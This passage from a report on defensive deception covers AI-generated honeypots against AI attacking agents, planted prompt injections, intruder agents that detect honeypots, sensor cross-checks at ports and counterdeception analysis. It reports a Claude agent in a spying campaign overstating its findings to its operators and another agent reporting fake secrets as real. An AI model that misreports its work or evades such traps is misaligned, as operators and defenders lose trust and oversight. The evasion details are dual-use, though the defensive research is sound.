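Defenders can look for whole sentences in places that normally hold short names. They can check an explanation against a record the intruder can't edit, such as a backup schedule kept on another system. They can also forbid the AI from closing an alert solely because of text inside it.

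Most evidence on whether such instructions work comes from defenders who planted them for attacking agents to read. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that several research teams did this in late 2024 to make agents reveal or sabotage themselves, and that developers increasingly train models to resist these instructions.

*AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that planting 13 fixed deceptions, including prompt injections, made no difference to how many web applications four 2026 models broke into. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3. AI defenders built on similar models would probably ignore crude planted instructions too. A false explanation may work better, because it gives the model no instruction to refuse.

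### The chance that a false credential catches an intruder

A honeypot is a fake system or account meant to attract intruders. Defenders also plant fake credentials, such as passwords or keys, that no legitimate user should need, so any attempt to use one sets off an alarm.

Suppose an intruder finds 100 credentials, 10 of them false, and tries 10 at random:

chance of trying a false one = 1 − (90/100 × 89/99 × … × 81/91) ≈ 0.67

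If the intruder recognises and avoids half the false credentials, it chooses from 95, of which 5 are false. The chance falls by only about a third, to 0.43.

An intruder's risk depends heavily on the number of tries. It is just 10% for an intruder who needs one login and succeeds on the first try. A capable agent also looks for the credential most likely to get it what it wants, rather than choosing at random. This can help or hurt the defender, depending on where the false credentials are.

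### Bait the intruder can ignore

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, used small models and a mock database to test decoys. In the first test, a model with 9.7 billion parameters ignored a fake backup file and a fake internal service. It read a real key that a debugging page had leaked and exported the protected records in six requests.

Ghifiardi then removed the leak and, in one version, put a false key in its place. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model attacked each version 20 times. It stole the records every time when the real key was exposed, and never after the leak was removed, with or without the false key. The false key therefore prevented no additional thefts, but in 19 of its 20 runs it revealed the intruder and triggered a block. With only 20 runs per version, the true success rate against either defended version could be as high as 16%, and larger models might find other routes.

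In a separate cloud test, an intruder lost access to the real records about 0.3 seconds after logging in to a honeypot. A legitimate user of the same service completed all 100 requests.

Wang and colleagues tested more capable models. They gave each of the four models three attempts at each of 15 web applications with known flaws. The table shows how many of the 60 pairs of model and application ended in a real break-in.

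| Defence | Break-ins out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| 13 fixed deceptions | 29 |
| Cowrie, a honeypot with scripted replies | 19 |
| HoneyLLMd, whose replies come from GPT-5.4-mini | 13 |
| AgentSnare | 0 |

The attacking models ignored fixed clues that didn't fit their current theory of how to break in, and dropped others after one or two checks. AgentSnare instead generates fake files, passwords and database records as the intruder requests them. A small language model writes them, and a separate program stores them so that a file stays the same if the intruder reads it again.

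The real application remained open to attack throughout, so AgentSnare had to keep the models interacting with the decoy. The models made about half of their tool calls in the decoy. They claimed to have finished the job 724 times, and 648 of those claims were based on evidence from the decoy.

### Moving the intruder to a copy

A defender can also redirect intruders to a decoy instead of relying on them to take an interest in it. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, had Claude Opus 4.8 read an application's source code, predict where an intruder would attack, and plan fake pages and credentials. During an attack, ordinary software watched each visitor. Once a visitor used a fake credential, opened a decoy page or attacked a predicted weak point, the software sent all that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

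They tested two attackers, Claude Opus 4.8 itself and ARTEX running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ARTEX is an open-source attack framework that spies and criminals were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. Both attackers had instructions to distrust conveniently placed shortcuts.

| Attacker and targets | Break-ins without defence | Break-ins with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 applications | 26 | 5 |
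| ARTEX, same 40 | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
| ARTEX, 20 new applications | 15 | 0 |

The 20 new applications are the fairest test, because the researchers had developed the defence on the other 40. Each application faced only one attack per setting, so the results are subject to chance. Across the applications that ARTEX had broken into without the defence, its true success rate against the defence could still be nearly 12%.

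Fixed deceptions had failed for Wang and colleagues, but the fixed traps worked here because the task was much easier. An intruder had to trip only one trap, and the software then controlled where its requests went. On the original 40 applications, ARTEX tripped its first trap after a median of six requests and 27 seconds. Its exploits still worked on the copy in 14 of those applications and in 12 of the 20 new ones, but they did no harm there.

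Roh and colleagues didn't compare the copy with blocking a visitor who trips a trap, which might protect the application just as well. The copy's likely advantage is that the intruder doesn't learn it has been noticed, and the defender can watch what it does next. In the experiments, each attacker used a single connection that the software could follow, but the software would treat a real intruder who changed address as an unknown visitor.

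### When the agent misreports what it found

Attacking agents sometimes deceive their own operators without help from a defender. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude Code agent against about 30 organisations. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, AI carried out 80–90% of the work. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude had often overstated its findings, sometimes claiming to have credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery.

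Defenders shouldn't count on such mistakes. Mittelsteadt and colleagues think they are quickly becoming less common, and cite the bug reports sent to the software project curl. In 2025, AI-generated reports of imaginary flaws were swamping programmes that pay people to find bugs. By 2026, curl was receiving more reports of confirmed flaws than before AI arrived.

Planted fake data can still fool some agents. In 30 of the 110 valid ARTEX runs against the defence, ARTEX reported a fake secret as genuine. In 20 of these, it had no working exploit, so the fake secret was its only apparent success. Five of the 30 reports labelled another item a decoy. In one of those five, ARTEX realised that an administrator's password was fake because the login failed, then reported a fake key from the same file as real.

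Opus 4.8 submitted no fake secret in 80 runs against the defence. Opus and ARTEX had different instructions and recorded their findings differently, so this doesn't prove that Opus was harder to fool. But it does suggest that the bait that fooled ARTEX might not fool the strongest models.

### Intruders who expect traps

Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, measured how much knowing what honeypots look like helps an AI intruder. Three open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, examined networks that mixed real services with fake ones, the honeypots. From the raw evidence, the models correctly identified 19% of the honeypots. When the researchers also gave them a list of known signs and explained what each one meant, they identified 97%. The models misclassified the real service as a honeypot 0.7% of the time.

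The signs of deception appeared about equally often with and without the list, so the models without it had the evidence but usually didn't interpret it as deception. If an intruder recognised false credentials at the same rates, the 0.67 chance of catching the intruder in the earlier example would fall to about 0.59 without the list and 0.03 with it.

The 97% figure applies to widely used honeypots whose flaws researchers have already published, which isn't the case for a decoy built for one application. Wang and colleagues tested AgentSnare against the Rouxii attacker, running on GPT-5.4 and given a warning. The attacker broke into none of the 15 applications, compared with three without a defence. It was more careful about what it reported, with 77.6% of its completion claims resting on decoy evidence, compared with 96.5% for GPT-5.4 without the warning. But it still made about 40% of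 its tool calls in the decoy, slightly more than the unwarned model.

Defenders often stop honeypots from contacting other machines, so that an intruder can't use them to attack someone else, but this restriction can also reveal the honeypot. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, designed an agent that exploits this. It faces 20 machines, 8 of them honeypots, and has a limited budget. It skips machines that look suspicious from outside. After entering a machine, it checks whether the machine can send data out, and leaves if not.

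The setup favours the intruder because every genuine machine was allowed to send data, whereas many servers in practice are not. Blocking unnecessary outgoing traffic from real servers as well would make them harder to distinguish from honeypots and harder to steal from.

Expecting traps can hinder human intruders. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an experiment with 130 professional security testers, in which those who knew that decoys might be present made less progress with more effort, even when they couldn't identify the decoys. A defender may therefore benefit from announcing that a network contains traps, though the GPT-5.4 test gives little sign that a warning slows an AI agent in the same way.

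### False traffic for an enemy navy to steal

Most of these traps are meant to catch the intruder, but a navy may prefer to leave an enemy spy in its network and choose what the spy steals. Solomon calls this a "computer network charade". When the navy discovers an enemy reading part of its network, it fills that part with false documents, emails, chat and database activity, or builds a honeypot to hold them. Software can generate this material in bulk, with unit names, positions, times and the kinds of mistakes people make.

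Random false data on a network makes the real information harder to find, while false data with a consistent pattern supports a particular story, such as the position of a decoy group. The US Navy's decoy groups of the 1950s had to fool radar operators and pilots. A modern decoy group might also need false fuel orders and flight schedules on the network, and the real carrier's network activity might have to drop or resemble that of another ship.

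Solomon considers the charade more practical than breaking into an enemy's surveillance network and altering its picture, which would be very difficult to sustain throughout a war. The deceiver can also find out whether the enemy has taken the planted material, whereas a deceiver trying to mistrain an enemy's ship classifier gets no such confirmation. But a record that someone copied a file doesn't show that anyone believed its contents.

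In 2013 Solomon argued that the charade would work partly because a person had to assess each interesting item. That argument is weaker now that an enemy can use language models to read everything it steals. Burying real information in random material is probably less effective than it was. A consistent false story may now be more effective, because language models can mistake repeated claims for independent confirmation.

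The Naval Postgraduate School has worked on combining network deception with false radio signals. Maule, Fitzpatrick and Balogh (2019), in *Cyber/Radio Frequency Military Deception in Naval Operations*, designed training scenarios that covered Wi-Fi, mobile phone, satellite and other radio links. In their design, sensors monitor the radio spectrum and software measures network traffic so that a commander can follow both, and AI helps automate the work. The two kinds of deception need to be coordinated because an enemy who intercepts a ship's radio and reads its email can compare them. The project produced models and scenarios but didn't measure whether an opponent believed the deception.

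### What deception costs the defender

Planning traps has become cheap. In experiments by Roh and colleagues, it cost a median of $2.00–2.40 and took 7–16 minutes per application. AgentSnare's small model answers commands in about 0.16 seconds on a single graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimate that using a leading commercial model instead would cost $0.72–3.61 per intruder.

Maintaining a trap is harder, because the application it imitates changes with every update, and a trap that no longer matches is easier to recognise. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a survey of 7,605 honeypots on the internet, 27% of which had not been updated for 31 months. A neglected honeypot can be worse than none. They also found flaws in common honeypots that let an intruder disable one without setting off its monitoring, or make another give out false information.

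Traps can also catch the defender's own staff and software. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate AI agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the false key it found on the debugging page, and the system blocked it. This undermines the basic assumption that only intruders touch decoys. If an organisation runs 500 agents and one in 100 uses a false key each month, it will have 60 false alarms a year and perhaps only one real intrusion. Ghifiardi therefore recommends responses that are limited and easy to reverse, such as a 15-minute block.

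Sending a suspect to a copy makes such a mistake more harmful. Roh and colleagues' software never returns a visitor to the real application, so an employee wrongly flagged as an attacker could spend a day entering orders into a copy that nobody reads. They ran a harmless program that followed links on the protected applications, and the defence never flagged it as an attacker in 117 runs. But the program didn't log in, search or upload files as real users do.

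A naval deception carries the same risk on a larger scale, because a supply officer may fill a false fuel order. Telling every officer which messages are false would prevent this, but each person who knows could leak the information. The navy also has to keep a list of the false material where an intruder in the same network can't find it.

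## Checking one sensor against another

Suppose ten contacts approach a port, one real warship and nine decoys. A sensor calls 90% of ships real, but it also calls 10% of decoys real. Each contact starts with odds of 1 to 9 of being the ship. As with intelligence reports, a sensor's report of "real" multiplies those odds by its strength:

strength = share of ships called real / share of decoys called real

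The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so one report that a contact is real raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:1. Counting confirms this: for every one ship and nine decoys, the sensor classifies an average of 0.9 ships and 0.9 decoys as real, so a contact that passes is equally likely to be either. If a second, independent sensor with the same error rates also classifies the contact as real, the odds rise to 9:1, or a 90% probability. If it instead classifies the contact as a decoy, the odds return to their starting value of 1:9.

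Two sensors are independent if a decoy that has fooled the first is no more likely than any other decoy to fool the second. If two displays draw on the same spoofed feed, the second only repeats the first, so the odds that the target is real stay even no matter how many such displays agree.

Partial dependence is harder to notice. A large, well-built decoy that fools the radar may also be more likely than most to fool the camera. If the camera accepts half of the decoys that got past the radar, its report multiplies the odds that the contact is the ship by only 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, which raises the probability from 50% to 64% instead of 90%. Testing each sensor separately can't reveal this, so a defender has to test both on the same decoys.

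A deceiver can also change the ratio by building better decoys. The table shows the chance that a contact is the ship, assuming each sensor still calls 90% of ships real.

| Share of decoys called real | After one report | After two independent reports |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 30% | 25% | 50% |
| 45% | 18% | 31% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |

The reports in the last row are worthless because decoys and ships produce them equally often. Making the ship look like a decoy has the same effect. If the sensors call only 10% of ships real, along with 10% of decoys, a report of "real" again leaves the chance that the contact is a ship at 10%. More sensors of the same kind won't help, so the defender needs one that measures something that still differs between ships and decoys, such as heat or movement.

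### Hiding from a camera, or fooling it

Reifschneider studied how a shore camera and a radar could together protect a port from uncrewed boats carrying explosives. The Houthis in Yemen have used fishing boats as camouflage for such attacks and have put dummies aboard to make boats look crewed. At 40 knots, a boat covers five nautical miles in under eight minutes.

An attacker can try to keep the camera from detecting the boat, or make it label the boat harmless. Reifschneider first tried to do both with computed patches on the hull. The patches hid the boat in 18–23% of attempts when the attacker had the detector itself, in 18–29% when the attacker had only a related model, and in 5–8% against a detector of a different design. Each rate comes from only 33 to 37 images, so the higher rate with the related model is probably due to chance. Severe glare and spray raised the miss rate by up to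 22 percentage points.

None of 420 attempts made a detector give the hostile boat a harmless label, but the attempts used only one method of making patches and few images. Earlier researchers, whom Reifschneider cites, made a detector label a car as a bus in more than 90% of trials, including physical ones.

An attacker gains little by hiding a boat from the camera if the defender also has radar. A simple presence check raises an alarm whenever the radar tracks something the camera doesn't detect, so a patch that hid the boat from the camera would trigger it. Physically disguising the boat as a pleasure craft defeats both the camera and the check, and requires no knowledge of the software. The camera detects the boat but labels it recreational, and no alarm sounds because the detection matches the radar track.

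### Comparing the label with the motion

Reifschneider's solution is to check whether the movement measured by radar fits the type of boat identified by the camera. An attacker can repaint a hull to look like a pleasure craft, but to pass this check the boat must also move like one all the way to its target.

The study compared two versions of the check. The speed check flags a boat that goes faster than nearly all harmless boats with the same label. The closing-speed check applies the same test to how fast the boat's distance from the port shrinks. For boats labelled recreational, the limits were 21.9 knots for speed and 10.9 knots for closing speed. Pleasure boats often speed past a port but seldom head straight for it at the same pace, so the closing-speed limit can be much lower. Reifschneider set the limits from harmless traffic alone, aiming for false alarms on about 5% of approaches.

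No public recordings of real attacks exist, so Reifschneider simulated them. Each simulation began with the recorded AIS track of a harmless vessel approaching a port, then switched to a simulated attack run at a chosen distance. The table shows how often the checks flagged boats labelled recreational that began a direct run within four nautical miles.

| Speed of attack run | Speed check | Closing-speed check |
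|---|---|---|
| 10 knots | 11% | 27% |
| 15 knots | 12% | 94% |
| 20 knots | 12% | 95% |
| 30 knots | 96% | 99% |

The low figures overstate what the checks detected. Most of the speed check's flags at 10 to 20 knots, and the closing-speed check's flags at 10 knots, came from the harmless part of the track, so they were false alarms. The gap between 12% and 94–95% also depends on the speeds chosen, since a boat doing 15 or 20 knots can't exceed the limit of 21.9 knots. At 30 knots the two checks perform almost equally well. The closing-speed check adds protection against direct attacks at speeds between about 11 and 22 knots.

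The camera's label contributed little to that result. When Reifschneider applied a single closing-speed limit of 14.1 knots to all vessels, the check still caught 91% of runs at 15 knots and 90% at 20. Most of the benefit therefore comes from measuring motion relative to the port. The label mattered more for boats disguised as sailing craft. The check caught all nine of those attacks when sailing craft had their own limit and none under the shared limit, though the nine came from only five recorded trips. The shared limit also flagged 12 of 151 harmless ferry approaches, because ferries normally come in fast.

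More elaborate methods did worse. Reifschneider fitted three kinds of statistical model to normal traffic, and the best detected about 80% of direct runs at 15 and 20 knots.

### Coming in at an angle

An attacker who knows about the closing-speed check can steer to one side of the port:

closing speed = speed × cosine of the angle between the boat's course and the direction of the port

A boat travelling at 20 knots, 60 degrees off the direct line to its target, closes at 10 knots and stays below both limits. If it holds that angle, it spirals inward. At 30 knots and 70 degrees, it closes at about 10.3 knots, but its speed triggers the other check. The table covers boats labelled recreational that began their run within four nautical miles, and counts a missed attack as zero warning.

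| Approach | Speed check | Closing-speed check | Median warning, out of run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 knots at 45° | 12% | 90% | 5.3 of 7.1 minutes |
| 20 knots at 60° | 11% | 27% | 0 of 10.1 minutes |
| 20 knots at 60°, turning in at 1 nautical mile | 12% | 93% | 0.5 of 8.0 minutes |
| 30 knots at 70° | 99% | 27% | 8.2 of 9.9 minutes |
| 20 knots toward a point 2 nautical miles to one side, then in | 11% | 100% | 16 of 18 minutes |

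The third row shows why a detection rate can be misleading. The closing-speed check caught 93% of those boats, but usually only after they had turned toward the port, with half a minute left. When the same attack began 12 nautical miles out, the median warning was about six seconds.

The checks still slow this attacker down. A boat that starts six nautical miles away and never approaches faster than 10.9 knots needs about 31 minutes to reach the port, compared with about 17 for a direct run at 20 knots. From 12 nautical miles, the 60-degree spiral takes 70 minutes. A patrol boat might investigate in that time, but only if something else has drawn attention to the contact.

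For direct attacks, warning time depends mostly on where the run begins. A boat that looks harmless until the last nautical mile and then accelerates to 30 knots gives no useful warning, even though the checks flag it. If the run begins at four nautical miles, the defender gets about five minutes, and at six, about nine. From 12 nautical miles, the speed check gives 19 minutes, but the closing-speed check gives fewer than 10 because it works only within six nautical miles of the port. Slower runs, at 15 to 20 knots, give 15 to 21 minutes when they begin at six or 12 nautical miles.

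### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated boats changed speed instantly and then held the new speed. A real attacker could accelerate gradually or weave, and might find a better combination of angle and late turn than the ones Reifschneider tried. The study also assumed that the disguise had already fooled the camera, since nobody tested a disguised boat in front of a camera.

The study's largest gap is that it used AIS tracks in place of radar. Radar loses contacts in waves, splits one boat into two tracks and joins two boats into one, and AIS has none of these faults. The study also assumed that every camera detection was matched to the right radar track, which would be hard to achieve in a crowded harbour. Small craft often carry no AIS, so the harmless traffic used to set the limits leaves out many of the boats found in a port. However, the AIS reports typically came about three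 minutes apart, so a radar that updates faster might give earlier warnings.

The sample was also small. The 121 attacks that began within four nautical miles at speeds typical of their disguise came from 56 recorded trips, and 104 of the attacks used the recreational label. Reifschneider presents the results as a way to choose which defences to test at sea, not as an estimate of how many real attacks a port would catch.

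### How many alarms a port can check

Flagging a boat when it fails either check produced false alarms on 4.9% of all harmless approaches (37 of 757) and 12.3% of those by recreational boats (31 of 253). At these rates, a port with 500 harmless approaches would get about 25 false alarms from ordinary mixed traffic, or about 60 if all the traffic were recreational, as it nearly might be on a summer weekend. The recreational rate matters more because a pleasure boat is the most plausible disguise for a fast attacker.

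If staff need ten minutes to examine each flagged boat by camera, radio or patrol craft, 25 alarms would take about four hours and 60 would take about ten hours. Many of the simulated attacks also allowed less than ten minutes' warning, so the port would need a quicker first response, such as calling the boat by radio.

Almost every alarm would be false. If one approach in 50,000 is an attack and the check catches 94% of attacks, staff will see about 2,600 false alarms for each real one. The check still helps because examining 5% of boats is much easier than examining all of them, but an operator could work for years without seeing a true alarm.

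Ships' crews already face far more alarms than this. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) describes data from 11 ships. One cruise ship averaged 105 alarms an hour, though its engineers had guessed 22. During one observed departure, the watchkeeper silenced 34 of 42 alarms as repetitive, irrelevant or illogical. Industries ashore try to stay below 30 alarms an hour, according to The Maritime Executive's *LR* (2026), and fewer than half of the ships met that target. Twenty-five alarms a day is well within it, but most ship alarms report a known fault in a machine, while these require someone to judge a stranger's intentions.

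### Lowering confidence when sensors disagree

A system can reduce its confidence in a contact that the other sensors don't support, instead of sounding an alarm. Researchers at the University of Plymouth tested this approach in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, using camera, radar and AIS recordings from an uncrewed boat off Plymouth between 2022 and 2024. Their system checks whether the other sensors show a ship where AIS says there is one, whereas radio fingerprinting checks the transmitter.

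A separate detector examined each sensor's display and gave every contact a confidence between 0 and 1. Three checks then adjusted that number. The first looked for a matching contact on another sensor. The second compared positions, converting places on the radar screen into places in the camera image and allowing for some error. The third compared the ship's size as reported by AIS with the size of its radar echo. Passing a check added a fixed amount, and failing subtracted it:

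new confidence = old confidence ± adjustment 1 ± adjustment 2 ± adjustment 3

The result can't go below 0 or above 1. Suppose each adjustment is 0.3 and a spoofer broadcasts a signal for a tanker where there is only open water. The false tanker starts at 0.75, fails all three checks and ends at 0.

The size check is meant to catch a cleverer spoofer, who places the false tanker over a real buoy so that radar picks up an echo in the right place but of the wrong size. With equal adjustments of 0.1, however, this tanker passes two checks and fails one, so its score rises from 0.75 to 0.85 even though the size check has exposed it. Equal adjustments work badly when one failure is decisive. The researchers let developers penalise some failures more than others, and a tanker with a buoy's echo ought to get a very large penalty.

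The table gives the mean squared error (lower is better). This is the average squared difference between the confidence and the true value, which is 1 for a real contact and 0 for a false one.

| Test | Detectors alone | With cross-checks | Another defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.171 | 0.121 | |
| Altered pixels | 0.499 | 0.323 | 0.195 (compressing the image) |
| Patch seen by camera | 0.254 | 0.000 | 0.199 (retraining on patches) |
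| 1 spoofed contact | 0.513 | 0.000 | |
| 3 spoofed contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | |
| 5 spoofed contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | |

The paper's claim of up to a 100% improvement against spoofing holds only for a single false contact. With three, the system still gave false contacts an average confidence of 0.69, compared with 0.80 without the checks. The researchers expected the checks to work better with more contacts because there would be more to compare. That fits the change from three contacts to five, but not the change from one to three. A likely explanation is that some of the false AIS and radar contacts matched each other.

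The perfect scores also follow largely from the design. A patch that fools only the camera has no radar echo, so the system disregards it. The same rule could lower the system's confidence in a real boat that only the camera can see. Without any attack, the errors were smaller on average but more spread out than before, which suggests that the system became less confident about some real contacts. It is meant to penalise a missing match only where it would expect one, such as for a large ship within radar range.

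Compressing the image worked better against altered pixels than cross-checking did, though it can erase small, distant boats. A defender could use both. The cross-checks raised processing time from about 0.1 to 0.28 seconds, which hardly matters for ships but might for a missile warning.

### Instruments that share a satellite signal

The arithmetic at the start of this section treats sensors as independent, but on many ships they aren't. RNT Foundation's *GNSS Interference in Maritime* (2026) summarises a Royal Institute of Navigation report based on surveys of more than 100 experts and 300 captains. The report found that satellite navigation feeds radar, radios, speed logs, clocks and satellite communications, many of which don't need it for their main job. Crews had to restart or adjust several of these systems by hand after interference. Shipping Telegraph's *Mapping GNSS interference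 on shipping from the Black Sea to the Gulf* adds the autopilot and the gyrocompass to the list.

In 2018, someone jammed GPS near Port Said, Egypt, and the captain of the car carrier Alliance Fairfax reported that all the bridge equipment went into alarm. The radar display failed because it took the ship's speed from GPS, and the electronic chart showed the ship jumping about, at times at more than 80 knots. An officer could not have checked the chart against the radar, because the jamming disrupted both at once. According to Nautilus Telegraph (2018), the crew anchored safely by eye, at night.

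The jamming at least made the failure obvious. A spoofer who shifted the position smoothly could keep the chart and every GPS-fed instrument in agreement, which would seem to confirm the false position.

Other shared inputs cause similar problems. *Detecting and Defending Against Malicious Attacks to Ship Sensors* (Wright, 2024) describes an experiment with electromagnetic interference aimed at a ship's heading sensor. The radar still worked, but its picture began to jitter and distort because the radar relied on the heading to orient it. Wright warns that built-in tests tend to miss a sensor that is degraded but hasn't failed, and that its errors can then spread through connected systems.

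Navigators have checks that avoid some of these dependencies. Admiralty (2025), the British chart publisher, advises crews to lay the radar picture over the electronic chart and see whether the coastlines line up. Crews can also compare the measured depth with the charted depth and take bearings on landmarks such as lighthouses, since the seabed and landmarks are much harder to spoof than GPS. They can also use dead reckoning, which calculates where the ship should be from its course and speed, but this isn't an independent check if the speed log takes its speed from GPS.

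### When one sensor outweighs the rest

A system may have several sensors and still base nearly all its conclusions on one. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that combine camera images with radar by attacking one sensor at a time. One attack blurred the picture as if the camera were shaking, an effect earlier researchers had produced by aiming sound at a camera's stabiliser.

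The mildest vertical blur lowered the average precision of the two object-detection models by 14% and 20%, and the strongest lowered both by 25%. Deleting 70% of the radar's points lowered precision by less than 3% in either model, and adding false points equal to half the number of real ones lowered it by at most 7%. The other three models estimate distance. In the most sensitive of these, error rose by 251% under the mildest blur but by less than 2% with the false radar points.

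The models resisted radar attacks mostly because they used their radar so little. In the detection models, the camera typically proposes the objects, and the software then keeps only the radar points that match a proposal. This discards false radar points, but also true ones that could have revealed something the camera missed. An attacker who can spoil the camera image therefore faces something close to a camera-only system. A naval system could have the reverse weakness if it trusts its radar and uses the camera only to label what the radar finds.

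Zhou and colleagues suggest adjusting each sensor's influence according to how reliable it seems at the time. Because a disagreement between sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, they propose predicting the scene from the preceding moments and giving less weight to whichever sensor departs further from the prediction. They haven't tested this method. A deception that alters the data slowly enough would probably go undetected, as it does with ship-tracking filters.

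### Forged agreement and the power to veto

Cross-checks assume that an attacker can't falsify both sides of the comparison. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) makes this point about software that compares a car's radio messages with data from the car's own sensors. The paper recommends sensors that an attacker would have to spoof in different ways, or hardware that proves nobody has tampered with a sensor's output.

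In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) tried to make camera and laser data agree on an object that wasn't there by inserting a false car or pedestrian at matching positions in both. The software reported the false object in 342 of 400 street scenes. This is weak evidence about sensor fusion because they put the false data straight into the files, and because their detector, PointPillars, normally uses only laser scans, so the false image may have had no effect. The US Navy did something similar with real equipment during the Cold War, when it gave a supply ship a carrier's radar echo and radio beacon.

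Requiring agreement also creates the opposite weakness. Take two independent sensors with the error rates from the start of this section:

| Rule | Ships accepted | Decoys accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must say "real" | 81% | 1% |
| Either sensor may say "real" | 99% | 19% |

A system that reports a ship only when both sensors detect it rejects almost every decoy, but an attacker who blinds one sensor can then hide every ship. If the system accepts a detection from either sensor, an attacker who controls one can't hide a ship from the other, but can add as many false ships as they like.

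*IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (2026) measured this effect in hospital alarms that use a patient's heart signal and a light-based pulse sensor. When the bedside monitor had raised a false alarm, the heart signal alone also triggered one in 40–52% of cases. Requiring the pulse sensor to agree cut this to at most 20% (one of five cases). But it also let an attacker who controlled only the pulse sensor suppress 23–45% of the alarms that would otherwise have sounded. Replaying two seconds of old pulse data suppressed 38%, and replays were the hardest kind of attack to detect.

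A port's choice of rule depends on which mistake would do more harm. The port could treat a contact as a possible threat when either sensor reports it, but require both to report it before anyone fires.

### Provoking false alarms on purpose

An attacker who can't pass a consistency check may still be able to lead defenders to distrust it. *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* describes a "Nuisance" adversary who does no damage but keeps setting off intrusion alarms, perhaps so that administrators will ignore the alarms or switch them off before the real attack.

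*RedHerring Attack* (2025) applies the idea to software that sorts text, such as a hate speech filter, paired with a second program that detects attempts to fool it. The attack alters a text so that the second program raises an alarm even though the filter still classifies the text correctly. A moderator who investigates finds nothing wrong and trusts the next alarm a little less. Attackers can also overload operators' attention by flooding them with alerts. In an example from *RADAMS* (2021), repeated failed logins to a power plant's database distract the operators from a slow change in the reactor's temperature.

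At sea, an attacker could do this simply by paying speedboat owners to head toward a naval base at 15 knots and then turn away. Each boat would set off the closing-speed check and turn out to be an ordinary pleasure boat. An attacker could also spoof the AIS positions of passing ships so that they disagree with radar. Both checks would be working correctly, so an engineer looking for a fault wouldn't find one.

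Experiments with drivers give some idea of how quickly people lose trust in warnings, though their results conflict. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received only true alerts moved aside faster than those who had received at least one false one, and a second false alert made no further difference. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers less likely to comply and others in which compliance hardly changed. These results may not apply to people guarding a port against an attack that might never come.

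Crews usually deal with nuisance alarms by finding the most frequent ones and fixing or removing them. On the ships that Lloyd's Register studied, the ten most frequent alarms made up nearly 39% of the total, and work on them cut one cruise ship's alarms by 21% in a week. This is a sound approach when the cause is a badly adjusted instrument, but if an opponent is provoking the alarms, the most frequent one may be the one the opponent most wants switched off.

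## Training, testing and fallback procedures

A navy also needs a way to decide what to do when its checks fail or contradict each other. Military analysts use the term "counterdeception" for detecting an opponent's deception. Reid and Black, who interviewed 19 experts, describe it as neglected compared with planning deception.

### Comparing explanations

*Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004) adapts the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method Richards Heuer developed for intelligence analysts. The analyst lists every plausible explanation and tests each piece of evidence against all of them. The adapted version also asks how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were false, a question people tend to skip. For example, krypton gas might suggest a nuclear programme, but companies also use it to find leaks in pipelines. Detecting it proves little in a country with many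 pipelines, and a government that wanted to frighten its neighbours could release some on purpose.

The method was applied to the Battle of Midway in June 1942, from Japan's side. Japan expected to surprise the Americans by invading the island, but American codebreakers had worked out most of the plan and the US carriers were waiting. False radio traffic placed those carriers in the south-west Pacific. Japan had clues that this was wrong. Nobody had sighted the carriers there since 17 May, they had no obvious reason to stay, and air patrols from Midway had extended their range from 500 to 700 miles. Japanese planners had raised the possibility of an ambush during their war games, but they never weighed all the evidence against all the explanations at once.

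Stech and Elsässer started with a 9% chance of an ambush, and their model raised it to 98% once they entered the evidence. That rise requires the evidence as a whole to be about 500 times as likely with an ambush as without one, and they estimated those likelihoods knowing how the battle ended. Their simple count of the evidence supports an ambush less strongly, with nine items for it and seven against, compared with eight for Japan's assumption and nine against. Even this nearly balanced count was reason enough to investigate further. They suggest that Japan could have made a feint towards New Guinea or Australia in late May to see whether any carriers responded.

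### A suspicious group of ships

Suppose a navy defending a coast detects six large radar contacts 180 nautical miles away, approaching at 15 knots. Intercepted radio traffic matches that of a landing force. The staff writes down three possible explanations and what it would expect to see if each were true.

| Evidence | Landing force | Decoys | Merchant ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing ships' berths at home | Empty | Probably occupied | Probably occupied |
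| Minesweepers ahead of the group | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Wakes and heat | Fit large ships | Too small or too even | Fit large ships |
| Radio traffic | Military, with replies | Military, perhaps with few replies | Commercial |
| Response to an approaching drone | Radars switch on, ships turn or shoot | Little or none | Perhaps a radio call |

The radio traffic is weak evidence because the opponent controls it completely and probably expects the navy to listen. The berths are better evidence, especially in a commercial satellite photograph from a few days earlier. The opponent may not have expected anyone to examine that port then. An older photograph is harder to stage, but the ships could have left since it was taken.

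The missing minesweepers would count as evidence against a landing only if the staff has looked where they should be. If cloud covered that stretch of water, the minesweepers could have been there unseen.

Sending a drone is one example of the experiments that the British wartime scientist R. V. Jones recommended to force an opponent to reveal something. If a ship shoots the drone down, at least one contact is a real warship. The result is harder to interpret if no ship fires, because a disciplined crew might choose not to shoot.

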